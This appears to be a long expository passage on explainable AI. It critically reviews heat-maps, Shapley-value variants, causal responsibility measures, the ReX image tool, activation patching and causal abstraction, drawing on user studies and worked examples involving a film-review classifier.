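The researchers turned these strategies into simulated readers and fitted them to the answers of 335 people online. When participants saw unsigned bars, 22% to 35% of sessions, depending on the dataset, best matched the strategy of ignoring the bars. The researchers inferred these figures from patterns of answers and did not observe the online participants' reasoning.

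People with signed bars predicted the models significantly better than people without explanations. This alone is weak evidence of understanding, because SHAP scores are complete and a reader can add them up to get the answer without learning anything about wine or the model. Stronger evidence is that people who had practised with either kind of bar generally still did better after the bars were removed than people who had never seen them, although the details differed between datasets. The study excluded 165 people who failed questions about how to read the display, so its results may be too optimistic for untrained readers.

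Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 experiments on heat-maps in image classification and found that they could improve people's performance but quite often had no effect or even made it worse. Heat-maps helped more often when people had to understand the AI, for instance by predicting its output, and then mostly on cases the AI got wrong. They helped less often when people had to judge the image itself with the AI's help, and then mostly on cases the AI got right. This is a problem for people such as radiologists, who most need help when the AI is wrong.

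The choice of heat-map method made little difference in Müller's review, possibly because readers respond to the general impression of a picture with bright patches and don't know the formula behind it. Readers' trust doesn't always depend on how the marks were chosen, either. Alqaraawi and colleagues cite an experiment by Lai and Tan in which highlighted words made people trust a machine's predictions more, even when the words were chosen at random.

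Heat-maps succeed most clearly at exposing simple faults. The developers of LIME trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies using pictures in which only the wolves had snow behind them. People who saw explanations of its predictions rightly came to trust it less. In *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2024) reports more generally that heat-maps were sufficient for finding biases in simple settings but ineffective in complex ones. One of the two reasons he considers is that heat-maps show which parts of an image influenced a model, but not which features it detected there. Anyone can recognize snow as a bad reason to call an animal a wolf. If the bright patch is the animal's face, the reader has to guess what about the face affected the prediction, as with "Mexican" in the restaurant review.

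### Stories about game-playing agents

Experts also supply explanations that heat-maps don't contain. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) reviewed how researchers used heat-maps to explain reinforcement learning agents, programs that learn by trial and error which actions earn rewards. In 11 papers on agents that play Atari video games, it found 46 claims based on heat-maps. All 46 treated the bright areas as the agent's focus, and 40 also explained its behaviour. Only three came with further experimental evidence.

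Some of the explanations attributed intentions to the agents. In the racing game Enduro, the highlighting on a heat-map shifted from the other cars to the mileage display when the agent had nearly reached its target, and the researchers wrote that the agent "celebrates in advance". In the submarine game Seaquest, an agent shot at a diver who was bright on the heat-map, supposedly because it had "misunderstood" the diver as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues object that it is unclear what observation could disprove such a claim.

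Atrey and colleagues propose stating each claim in three parts: certain objects are bright on the heat-map, the agent has therefore learned a certain representation, and this representation results in a certain behaviour. The representation is what Jacovi and colleagues found missing from feature attribution. A researcher can then change the game and check whether the heat-map changes as the claim implies. Atrey and colleagues tested three claims this way, using versions of the games that let them move objects and alter the score directly. Editing pixels, as most heat-map methods do, can produce screens that the game would never generate.

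In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. Agents often open a tunnel through the wall, which lets the ball bounce around behind it. The tunnel was bright on the heat-map, which seemed to support the popular idea that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. If the agent had learned this, the tunnel should have stayed bright wherever it was. But it became dimmer when researchers moved the bricks to the left and brighter when they moved them to the right. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern.

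In Amidar, the player has to travel along every path on the board while avoiding enemies. On the heat-maps, the displayed score was often as bright as the player, so perhaps the agent used it to keep track of its route. The researchers held the score constant, made it count down from 3,000, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. The agent earned less reward, by an amount that depended on the change, but the score stayed about as bright as in the original game.

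Enemies in Amidar seemed brighter on the heat-map when they were close to the player. But when the researchers moved the enemies closer or further away, distance and brightness were almost uncorrelated, with correlations between −0.06 and 0.04 for all five enemies.

These results undermine the inference from the heat-maps more than they refute the stories themselves. In Breakout, the researchers measured the tunnel's brightness, not where the agent sent the ball, so the agent may still have aimed at tunnels in other positions. The Amidar results even support part of the original claim, because the agent's performance did depend on the displayed score, though the heat-map could not show how the agent used it.

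For two of the three claims that already had experimental support, the experiments tested behaviour directly. Annasamy and Sycara suspected from their heat-maps that an agent playing Ms. Pac-Man had memorized its positions. They placed an extra pellet next to a route it had followed in training, and the agent went past without eating it. They also turned a triangular formation upside down in Space Invaders, and the agent kept shooting from the left, which no longer worked.

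### Whether it is a mistake to ascribe reasons

"Celebrates in advance" and "has memorized its positions" both describe a program in human terms, but the second led to a testable prediction. Some philosophers argue that leading to such predictions is enough to justify attributing beliefs or goals. Jacovi and colleagues leave the question open, noting that philosophers disagree about whether such attributions to AI can ever be correct and that people make them regardless.

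The philosopher John Zerilli gives the most direct defence in *Explaining machine learning decisions* (2020). He is concerned with explanations that help people judge whether an automated decision was justified. Courts, public bodies and companies usually give such explanations in terms of beliefs and desires. For example, a judge passed a lenient sentence because she wanted to rehabilitate the offender and believed he was remorseful. Nobody asks for an account of the judge's brain, although Zerilli classes humans with deep networks as systems too complex for anyone to follow step by step.

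He argues that an explanation of an automated decision is often good enough if it takes the form of beliefs and desires, or something close to it, and lets people track how the system behaves. On this view, researchers who put readable explanations ahead of complete or fully faithful ones have "broadly the right approach".

Zerilli builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways to predict what something will do. The *physical stance* uses the laws of physics, and the *design stance* uses knowledge of what each part is for. The *intentional stance* treats the thing as a rational agent that acts on its beliefs and desires. In Dennett's favourite example, someone who assumes that a chess computer knows the rules and wants to win can predict its moves far more easily than someone who studies its circuits. Successful predictions justify the stance, even if the computer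 doesn't want anything in the way a person does. *Understanding the Unforeseen via the Intentional Stance* (2022) recommends the intentional stance for agents that learn their behaviour, while accepting that these agents may have no access to the rationale for what they do.

This gives a standard for judging social attributions that does not depend on a heat-map having caused anything. Both of the following statements ascribe human attitudes to software, but only the first would help a user. "The classifier holds it against a film that it is about Iran" meets the standard because it correctly predicts the label of the Hawaii review, while "the classifier was swayed by the reviewer's disappointment" does not meet it.

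The comparison with judges has limits, however. A judge gives her own reasons, and others can question her about them or appeal. A heat-map contains no reasons, so the reader invents them, and nobody else has vouched for them. The reader's explanation therefore has to be judged mainly by Zerilli's requirement that it track the system's behaviour, which a heat-map alone rarely meets. Annasamy and Sycara had to add the pellet to find out whether their interpretation was right.

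The intentional stance is also least reliable when a system is faulty, which is when explanations matter most. Users who take this stance predict what the system would do if it acted sensibly on its goals. An agent that wanted to recognize dogs would not rely on a watermark, so they have no reason to expect that error. Engineers looking for such faults need the design stance, or what Halina (2023), in *Intentional and mechanistic explanation in the context of AI*, calls mechanistic explanation. Zerilli accepts that some cases require explanations deeper than beliefs and desires.

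For a person affected by a decision, an ascribed reason can still be useful if it implies something specific. Suppose a bail system recommends detention, and the court tells the defendant that the system "considered him likely to flee because he has no fixed address". The court can add an address to the record and run the system again. If it still recommends detention, the lack of an address did not make the difference, even if the heat-map highlighted it strongly.

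## Giving a heat-map a definite causal question

The court's test works because it answers a specific question: would the recommendation change if the record contained an address? A heat-map's scores can be just as definite if its designer states what the label is compared with, what replaces a missing feature and how the score counts causes. Answering questions about the steps between input and output also requires experiments on the model's internal values.

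### Naming the foil

"Why is this a husky?" can mean "why a husky and not a shih-tzu?" or "why a dog and not a cat?" Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Saliency Maps* that fur texture may help distinguish a husky from a shih-tzu but not a dog from a cat. They classify heat-maps by *reference frame* (with or without a stated foil) and by *granularity* (a single class, such as "husky", or a group, such as "dog").

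Most methods can produce all these kinds of heat-map, because they explain whatever number they receive as the model's output. To ask why the picture is a husky and not a shih-tzu, one replaces the husky score with a difference:

*f*(*x*) = *f*_husky(*x*) − *f*_shih-tzu(*x*)

A group's score is the sum of its members' scores. Suppose the muzzle adds 3 to both breeds' scores and the blue eyes add 2 to the husky score only. The muzzle ranks first in the ordinary husky heat-map. In the contrastive one, the eyes get 2 and the muzzle gets 0, because the muzzle raises both breeds' scores equally.

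Elisha and colleagues devised four measures of faithfulness, one for each kind of question below. They blacked out the highest-scoring 10% of pixels, then 20%, and so on up to 90%, and tracked the model's probabilities. They tested ten methods on four image networks and three datasets. The table gives the results for one network, ResNet-50, on ImageNet photographs. Higher scores are better.

| Question | Iterated integrated attributions | Grad-CAM | Integrated gradients |
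|---|---|---|---|
| Why a sports car and not a convertible? | 25.1 | 22.6 | 13.5 |
| Why a sports car and not another car? | 5.4 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| Why a car? | 46.2 | 42.6 | 27.6 |
| Why a car and not a truck? | 36.4 | 32.5 | 23.5 |

Iterated integrated attributions, which extends integrated gradients to several network layers, ranked first on all four measures for every network. Three of the study's four authors helped develop that method.

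The measures have weaknesses of their own. For two single classes, the formula is

AUC[*f*_A(*x*_α) − *f*_B(*x*_α)]

where A is the predicted class, B is the runner-up, *x*_α is the picture after blacking out a share α of the pixels, and AUC is the area under the resulting curve. The blacked-out pixels are those that favour B over A, so a good heat-map should leave A well ahead. But if A was far ahead to begin with, a heat-map that marked only irrelevant background would score well too, because the formula does not subtract the original gap.

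Elisha and colleagues also conclude from the higher scores in the last two rows that groups are easier to explain than single classes. This comparison is unreliable because the four formulas measure different quantities. The formula for "why a car?" averages the fall in probability over a group of at least five classes. Probabilities add up to 1, so this average cannot exceed 20%. The published scores reach 46.6, so they must be on some other scale.

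The study tested its framework only by masking pixels, with no human readers, although its subtitle calls the framework "human aligned". It is therefore unknown whether people interpret a heat-map more accurately when it comes with a foil. Contrastive highlights at least let the user choose the foil and mark the passage that seems to support it.

A foil also specifies only the alternative label, not the alternative input. The film-review classifier has two labels, so "why negative and not positive?" adds little to "why negative?" Asking what would have happened if the film had been about Hawaii compares two reviews, and even with a foil, the heat-map's designer still has to decide what replaces "Iran".

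### What happens to the missing feature

Interventional Shapley values draw the unknown features from all cases, while conditional ones draw them only from cases that match the known features. Sarpong and Commey note that the two agree only if the features are independent.

In the earlier example from Janzing and colleagues, the data has two identical columns, *x*₁ and *x*₂, which are 0 half the time and 1 half the time, and the model outputs *x*₁. The average outputs for the input (1, 1) show where the two versions differ.

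| Known columns | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| *x*₁ | 1 | 1 |
| *x*₂ | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The only difference is in the row for *x*₂. Setting *x*₂ to 1 leaves *x*₁ at its average, but observing that *x*₂ is 1 reveals that *x*₁ is 1 as well. The Shapley value of *x*₂ averages what it adds when it arrives first and when it arrives second:

Interventional: ½(0.5 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0

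Conditional: ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.25

The interventional scores for the two columns are therefore (0.5, 0), and the conditional scores are (0.25, 0.25). The interventional scores show which columns the program uses, while the conditional scores show how much each column helps someone predict the program's output.

Suppose *x*₁ records whether a defendant lives in a certain district, and *x*₂ records whether the defendant belongs to a minority that includes everyone in the district and no one outside it. The interventional score for *x*₂ is 0 because the bail system ignores the column for minority status, while the conditional score is 0.25 because the system's recommendations still correlate with minority status. A programmer looking for unused inputs needs the interventional score, but that score would badly mislead a court worried about discrimination.

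Janzing and colleagues also compared the versions on linear models, using synthetic data and smartphone movement records. They took the correct score to be α*ⱼ*(*xⱼ* − E[*Xⱼ*]), a feature's coefficient times its distance from the average, and concluded that the interventional version came closer. This is weak support, because in a linear model a feature changes the interventional average by exactly that amount, whichever other features are known. By treating that amount as the correct score, they had already assumed that the interventional version was right.

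### Adding a causal graph

Neither version describes what would happen if someone changed the feature in the real world. *Causal Shapley values* are meant to do so. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) uses the term only for scores that account for causal relationships between the features, whereas "interventional" scores cover only the prediction program. Calculating causal Shapley values requires a causal graph, with arrows showing which features affect which.

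With a causal graph, the scores in the example depend on why the columns match. If *x*₁ causes *x*₂, changing *x*₂ does not affect *x*₁, and the scores are (0.5, 0). If *x*₂ causes *x*₁, changing *x*₂ also changes *x*₁, and the scores are (0.25, 0.25). An *asymmetric* version considers only the orders in which causes come before their effects. If *x*₂ causes *x*₁, this version gives (0, 0.5). The column that the program never uses gets all the credit because it is the original source of the difference. The same program, input and data can therefore produce three different heat-maps, each correct for a different question.

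The choice also affects the earlier example in which age raises blood pressure but not the risk of disease. For the ill younger patient, interventional Shapley values give blood pressure 0 and age 1. The symmetric causal version gives each 0.5. The asymmetric version, with age added first, gives blood pressure 1 and age 0. Haufe and colleagues would want age to get 0 because it has no association with the disease.

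Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, find fault with all these versions. In their example, *x*₁ affects the output both directly and through *x*₂, which also depends on other factors. The interventional version omits the effect through *x*₂. The conditional version uses *x*₂ as evidence about its cause, *x*₁. The asymmetric versions give *x*₁ no credit for its joint effect with *x*₂, because *x*₁ is always added before *x*₂.

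Sun and colleagues' method, DAG-SHAP, assigns scores to the arrows of the graph instead of to the features. An intervention can then change what *x*₁ passes directly to the output without changing what it passes to *x*₂. They show that DAG-SHAP is the only method that satisfies all four properties they consider essential, but another researcher might choose different properties.

The more serious limitation is that DAG-SHAP requires a graph as an input, and a wrong arrow can move credit from one feature to another, as in the example with two columns. A graph may be available for a few medical measurements, but it is hard to say what one would look like for the 13 words of a film review, because the writer chose them together.

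### Degrees of responsibility

A heat-map can also start from a definition of *actual causation*, which specifies when one event caused another in a particular case. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, begin with an election won by 11 votes to 0. No single vote made the difference, so on the classic account nobody's vote caused the victory. They count a vote as a cause if it would have been decisive under some change to the other votes, and define its *degree of responsibility* as

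1/(*k* + 1)

where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before the vote becomes decisive. In an 11–0 election, five other voters have to switch sides first, so each winning vote has a responsibility of 1/6. In a 6–5 election it is 1. Anything that is not a cause gets 0.

Unlike integrated gradients and Shapley values, the measure distinguishes the two classifiers. In the AND model, removing "Iran" alone changes the label, so *k* is 0 and each word scores 1. In the OR model, removing "Iran" changes the label only after "disappointed" has been removed, so *k* is 1 and each word scores 1/2. The scores for the AND model add up to 2, so the measure does not satisfy completeness, the property that made the other methods give both models the same heat-map.

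In the classifier that adds up word scores, "Interesting" counts +2, "disappointed" −1 and "Iran" −3, and the total of −2 makes the label negative. If removal is the only permitted change, the responsibilities for the negative label are:

- **"Iran": 1.** Removing it raises the total to +1.
- **"disappointed": 1/3.** It is decisive only if both "Interesting" and "Iran" are gone. The total is then −1 with the word and 0 without it.
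- **"Interesting": 0.** Removing it can only make the total more negative.

These scores have a meaning that a reader could check by hand, but they depend on which changes are permitted. If "delighted" counts +3, replacing "disappointed" with it raises the total to +2 and changes the label on its own, so "disappointed" would then score 1 as well.

Some evidence suggests that people judge responsibility this way. Miller describes experiments in which teams won or lost a game depending on how accurately their members counted triangles in a picture. The definition predicted participants' judgments better than a simple counterfactual model or a model based on the size of each player's counting error. But participants were judging people, and nobody has shown that readers apply the same rule to coloured words.

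The name "responsibility" could also encourage the social attribution that heat-maps already invite. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave intentions out of their definition. They define *blame* separately, as the responsibility someone should expect to bear given what they know. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one rifle has live bullets, but none of them knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. A word has no knowledge or purpose, even if its responsibility is 1, and its score is not evidence that the classifier held anything against the film.

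*Explaining Image Classifiers* (Chockler and Halpern, 2024) uses a later, modified definition of a cause, which allows other features to be held at their actual values but not changed. Under this definition, the two words together cause the OR model's label, but neither does so alone. The responsibility is still 1/2, but it now applies to the pair rather than to a single word.

Responsibility scores need no access to a classifier's internals, as *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (2026) notes, but they explain single decisions, not its general behaviour. They can also miss how a decision came about. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first. A causal model that includes the order of arrival gives Suzy a responsibility of 1/2 and Billy 0, but one that records only who threw gives them both the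 same score.

A classifier could have the same structure. Suppose it first looks for "Iran" and outputs "negative" if it finds the word, and looks for "disappointed" only if it does not. Its outputs are identical to the OR model's, so any method that relies only on inputs and outputs must give each word 1/2. But in the review that contains both words, the program never looked for "disappointed", and we could learn this only by inspecting the program.

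### Responsibility maps for images

The most developed use of these ideas is ReX, a tool for image classifiers. Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, define an explanation as a set of pixels that produces the original label when a fixed masking value replaces all the others, provided that no smaller set within it would also do so. Finding such sets exactly is intractable, so ReX approximates:

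1. It divides the picture at random into four rectangles.
2. It runs the network on every combination of masked and unmasked rectangles.
3. It scores each rectangle by its part in the combinations that keep the label.
4. It divides the high-scoring rectangles again, leaving any other rectangle they depend on unmasked, until the pieces contain fewer than ten pixels.
5. It repeats the process, by default from 20 random divisions, and averages the scores into a *responsibility map*.
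6. It adds pixels to a blank picture in order of score until the network outputs the original label.

Chockler and colleagues applied the last step to each method's heat-maps for ImageNet images. ReX generally needed fewer pixels than the alternatives to recover the label. The table shows the average share of the picture each method needed.

| Network | ReX | Grad-CAM | LIME | Integrated gradients |
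|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 3.3% | 4.9% | 6.5% | 40.6% |
| ConvNeXt | 2.9% | 3.4% | 4.9% | 34.1% |
| ViT | 16.9% | 62.8% | 22.5% | 47.1% |

This comparison favours ReX because it is the only one of these methods designed to find small sufficient sets, but the comparison does show that the ranking is useful for finding them.

The scores in a responsibility map can measure something other than 1/(*k* + 1). Chockler and colleagues define a pixel's *sufficient responsibility* as 1 divided by the size of the smallest explanation that contains it. Applied to words, this gives each word a score of 1 in the OR model, where either word is enough, and 1/2 in the AND model, where the label needs both. The original measure gives the reverse, because it starts from the full input and counts the changes needed before a feature becomes necessary, while sufficient responsibility starts from a blank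 input and counts the features that must be restored to recover the label.

The study is inconsistent about which of the two measures ReX computes. It describes the algorithm as counting the regions that must be masked before a given region becomes decisive, which is the original measure. But in one of its examples, the network needs both of two regions, and each scores 0.5. That fits sufficient responsibility, since the original measure would give each region 1. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) uses the clearer name "sufficient explanation" for the sets of pixels.

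Many pictures have several explanations, each sufficient for the label. In a picture of a bus, the rear tyre was enough, and so was the front tyre together with a sliver of the rear one. Chockler and colleagues extracted four explanations from a photograph of a starfish. A map of the starfish does badly on a deletion test because the label doesn't change until the pixels in all four regions are deleted. They reasonably conclude that such a result isn't evidence of a bad explanation.

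A region marked by ReX has an exact meaning: the network outputs "bus" for these pixels on this background. This explanation has the same limits as a highlight that passes predict-select-verify. A mostly blank picture may be unlike anything in the training data, another masking value might give another region, and the network might still have output "bus" without the rear tyre. The reader also has to guess what about the tyre mattered.

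### Activation patching

Researchers can intervene on a model's internal values, or activations, to find out what happens between input and output. In *activation patching*, they run the model on two inputs, copy an activation from one run into the other, and let the model finish that run.

Suppose the film-review classifier computes two internal values, one from the country's name and one from the opinion words, then adds them. The table shows the results of patching values from the Iran review into the Hawaii review.

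| Run | Country value | Opinion value | Total | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran review | −3 | +1 | −2 | Negative |
| Hawaii review | 0 | +1 | +1 | Positive |
| Hawaii review, country value from Iran | −3 | +1 | −2 | Negative |
| Hawaii review, opinion value from Iran | 0 | +1 | +1 | Positive |

Copying the country value turns the Hawaii review negative, but copying the opinion value has no effect. The difference between the two reviews therefore affects the label through the country value. Occluding "Iran" would show that the word matters, but not whether it affects the label through the country value or the opinion value.

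According to Joshi and colleagues, researchers often describe the component they patched as *the* mechanism behind a behaviour. A successful patch shows only that changing the component is enough to change the output. Testing whether the component is also necessary requires a patch in the other direction, such as copying the Hawaii country value into the Iran review. Even if both patches succeed, they don't show what the component represents, because the values in a real network aren't labelled "country" and "opinion".

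### Causal abstraction

*Causal abstraction* tests a complete hypothesis about how a network works, expressed as a simple causal model. Researchers check whether interventions on the network have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the model. The Stanford AI Lab explains this with a network that correctly adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two, stores the result as *S*₁, and then adds the third.

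1. Run the simple model on 1, 3 and 5. *S*₁ is 4 and the output is 9.
2. Run it on 4, 5 and 6. *S*₁ is 9 and the output is 15.
3. Return to the first input and replace its *S*₁ with 9. The output becomes 9 + 5 = 14.
4. Choose the part of the network that might store *S*₁, and copy its activation from the run on 4, 5 and 6 into the run on 1, 3 and 5.
5. Check whether the network outputs 14.

An output of 14 is evidence that this part of the network does the job of *S*₁. If the network and the simple model agree for every pair of inputs, the simple model is an accurate higher-level description of what the network does. The share of exchanges on which they agree is the *interchange intervention accuracy*. A network can classify every ordinary input correctly and still score low on this measure, because it reaches the right answers in a different way from the simple model.

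This comes closer than any heat-map to the causal chain that Jacovi and Goldberg asked for, because it lists the steps in order and tests each one. The Stanford AI Lab classes LIME and methods that only manipulate inputs as causal models with two variables, an input and an output. On that view, these heat-maps have a causal chain with no intermediate steps.

Someone still has to propose the hypothesis, and *S*₁ could be in astronomically many places in a large network. The Stanford AI Lab uses feature attribution to narrow the search, which is sensible because an intervention then tests the scores. Researchers can also include the exchanges in training so that the network learns to follow the simple model. The explanation then describes a network built to fit it, much as Jacovi and Goldberg recommended for highlights.

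### What each kind of evidence supports

Joshi and colleagues sort claims about models using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of causal questions. Their example is a language model's refusal to answer harmful requests.

| Level | Question | A positive result supports | It does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations go together with refusal? | One can predict refusal from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
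| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Changing them here affects refusal under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or it will withstand new attacks |
| Counterfactual | Would a different activation have made the model refuse this request? | It would have done so in this run | The same holds for other requests |

The levels also help sort heat-maps. Conditional Shapley values are associations, because they depend on which feature values occur together in the data. Interventional Shapley values average the effects of many interventions. Occlusion and degrees of responsibility concern one particular input, so they belong with the counterfactuals.

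Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled data, which seems too pessimistic when the claim specifies an exact change to a fixed model. Anyone can run the same review again with "Hawaii" in place of "Iran", or with one activation set to zero, and check the output. Their warning does apply to changes described in human terms. Testing "the label would have been positive if the model had not picked up the reviewer's disappointment" requires knowing which activations represent disappointment and nothing else.

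In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared 186 claims from 50 papers on the inner workings of models with the evidence behind them. Roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. This estimate depends on how one interprets words such as "encodes", which some researchers may use loosely. Joshi and colleagues attribute the mismatch more to unsettled terminology than to unreliable findings.

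### Several explanations for one network

Internal experiments can also support more than one explanation. Suppose the film-review classifier stores the country in two places and, like the OR model, outputs "negative" if either one signals Iran. Patching either one into the Hawaii review changes the output to "negative", so two research teams could each conclude that they had found the mechanism. Removing only one from the Iran review changes nothing, so a third team could conclude that neither matters.

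*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* considers such overdetermination common in neural networks. It distinguishes this from *underspecification*, in which several explanations fit the same inputs and outputs, as with the program that stops at "Iran". Limiting the kinds of explanation researchers may propose reduces underspecification. Overdetermination calls for more targeted interventions, such as disabling both stored copies of the country at once.

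The paper cites exhaustive studies of very small networks that found many incompatible explanations for the same behaviour. Some of those networks were untrained and had random weights. Other work it cites found that causal abstraction can also produce explanations for random networks. This is probably partly because there are so many places to look that a flexible enough search is likely to find something that fits.

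A simpler demonstration uses BERT with random weights. The researchers recorded its activations for 300 sentences from film reviews and trained a probe to predict sentiment from them, with some success. Random weights transform the input but preserve some information about its words, so a probe can still detect traces of "dreadful". The activations therefore contain information about sentiment that the network cannot have learned to use, because it was never trained.

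The paper recommends comparisons with partly altered networks as well as fully random ones. Randomizing a single block of layers, or using a partly trained copy, can help show where or when the relevant structure arose. In the paper's test on probes, comparison with random networks eliminated some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller. The paper calls comparison with random networks a low bar, because a finding can pass it and still be only one of several explanations that fit.
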